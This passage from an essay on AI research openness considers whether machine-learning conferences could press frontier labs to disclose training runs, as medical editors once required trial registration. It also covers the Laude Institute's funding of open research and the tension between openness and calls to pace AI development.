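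Conferences would also have to decide how much a report must contain. The labs would stay away if conferences insisted on the training recipe, but accepting reports without it would lend the conferences' prestige to the kind of document that critics of the GPT-4 report said was masquerading as research. Conferences could instead review only the tests a company ran and the conclusions it drew from them, and prominently list what the company had left out. Slow review would be another problem. *Nature* published the R1 paper eight months after the model's release, and a lab may replace a model in that time.

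### Acting together

The medical editors acted together with very little organisation. According to Van der Weyden (2007), in *The ICMJE and URM*, their committee had no constitution, no chair and no power over other journals. It had influence because drug companies badly wanted to appear in its members' journals, and because the members announced the same rule at the same time. ICMJE (2005) reported that many other journals had adopted the rule by the following year.

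NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are similarly prominent in machine learning, and Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that a reproducibility checklist introduced at NeurIPS in 2019 spread to the other two. But a checklist requires very little of companies. Conference organisers also change frequently, whereas Van der Weyden had belonged to the editors' committee since 1995. A succession of volunteers would find it harder to agree on a rule that companies disliked and then defend it for several years.

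The most direct copy of the medical rule would require a lab to register a large training run before starting it, or lose the right to publish any paper about the resulting model at these conferences. There seems to be no proposal for this either. The rule would make *q* much higher, because a lab that never intends to publish its recipe may still want to publish safety research on the model. *v* would remain modest, since Anthropic already publishes much of its safety research on its own websites and could move the rest there. The rule would therefore work only if *c* were very low. Some labs might accept an entry giving the date, the purpose and a broad range for the computing power, and outsiders would at least learn that the run existed.

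### Paying for an open frontier

Funders can support ambitious research by people who still publish, instead of putting pressure on the labs. Heath (2026) reports in *The fight to keep AI research in the open* that Andy Konwinski, co-founder of the software company Databricks and the AI search company Perplexity, is spending $100 million of his own money on this through the Laude Institute. Konwinski thinks the labs are hollowing out universities. According to Heath, the labs now pay over ten times as much as universities, up from two to three times a decade ago.

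By June 2026 the institute had given quick "Slingshot" grants to 15 research teams, one of which built a benchmark that Anthropic's chief executive mentioned when the company launched Claude 4. Its larger Moonshots programme gives eight teams $250,000 each to develop a project for six months and compete for $10 million over several years. Bak-Coleman (2026) reports in *Oh Laude-y!* that the US National Science Foundation is contributing $17.25 million, and thinks the programme resembles a start-up accelerator and favours topics that industry likes. The institute also has ties to industry, since its board includes Jeff Dean, who tightened Google's publication rules in 2023.

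On 30 June the institute held Open Frontier, a one-day meeting in San Francisco for AI researchers, academics and company executives. *The AI frontier is closing* (Heath, 2026) describes widespread concern there that a few closed labs were accumulating too much of the field's talent, computing power and data. Konwinski told the participants that the frontier would close through decisions by people like them.

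Konwinski's $100 million is small by the labs' standards. At OpenAI's 2025 average of $1.5 million per employee, it would cover a year of stock-based pay for about 67 people. He hopes open researchers can control the benchmarks that companies try to do well on. This could give conferences some indirect influence, because academics who build benchmarks still want their papers accepted and have to follow the conference's rules. A funder can also set conditions before a project begins. Neither the benchmarks nor the funding conditions would give a conference any say over a lab's own training runs, and labs could use whatever the open researchers published without sharing anything in return.

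More open capabilities research could also increase the risks of AI. Konwinski says he worries less about safety than about who controls the technology. Semafor's *Laude Institute ramps efforts to bring more AI research to light* (2025) suggested that secrecy might slow AI progress, which people who think AI is advancing too fast would see as a benefit. Willison reports that four weeks after the Open Frontier meeting, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter's main request is about pacing, not secrecy, and Anthropic and OpenAI profit from keeping their methods private. Still, the pace would be harder to control if every developer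 could read about the most efficient ways to train a model.

The objection applies most strongly to funding or rewarding the publication of better training methods. It applies much less to asking labs where their data came from, how much computing power they used or how they tested a model, because competitors would learn far less from the answers. Confidential review of safety claims would reveal even less to them.

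If open researchers found a dangerous method, a conference could do little to contain it. In 1940 physicists relied on journals to reach the whole field, so an editor could keep a paper from most readers by holding it back. NeurIPS lets authors post preprints before review, so thousands of people could read about the method before an ethics reviewer sees the paper.
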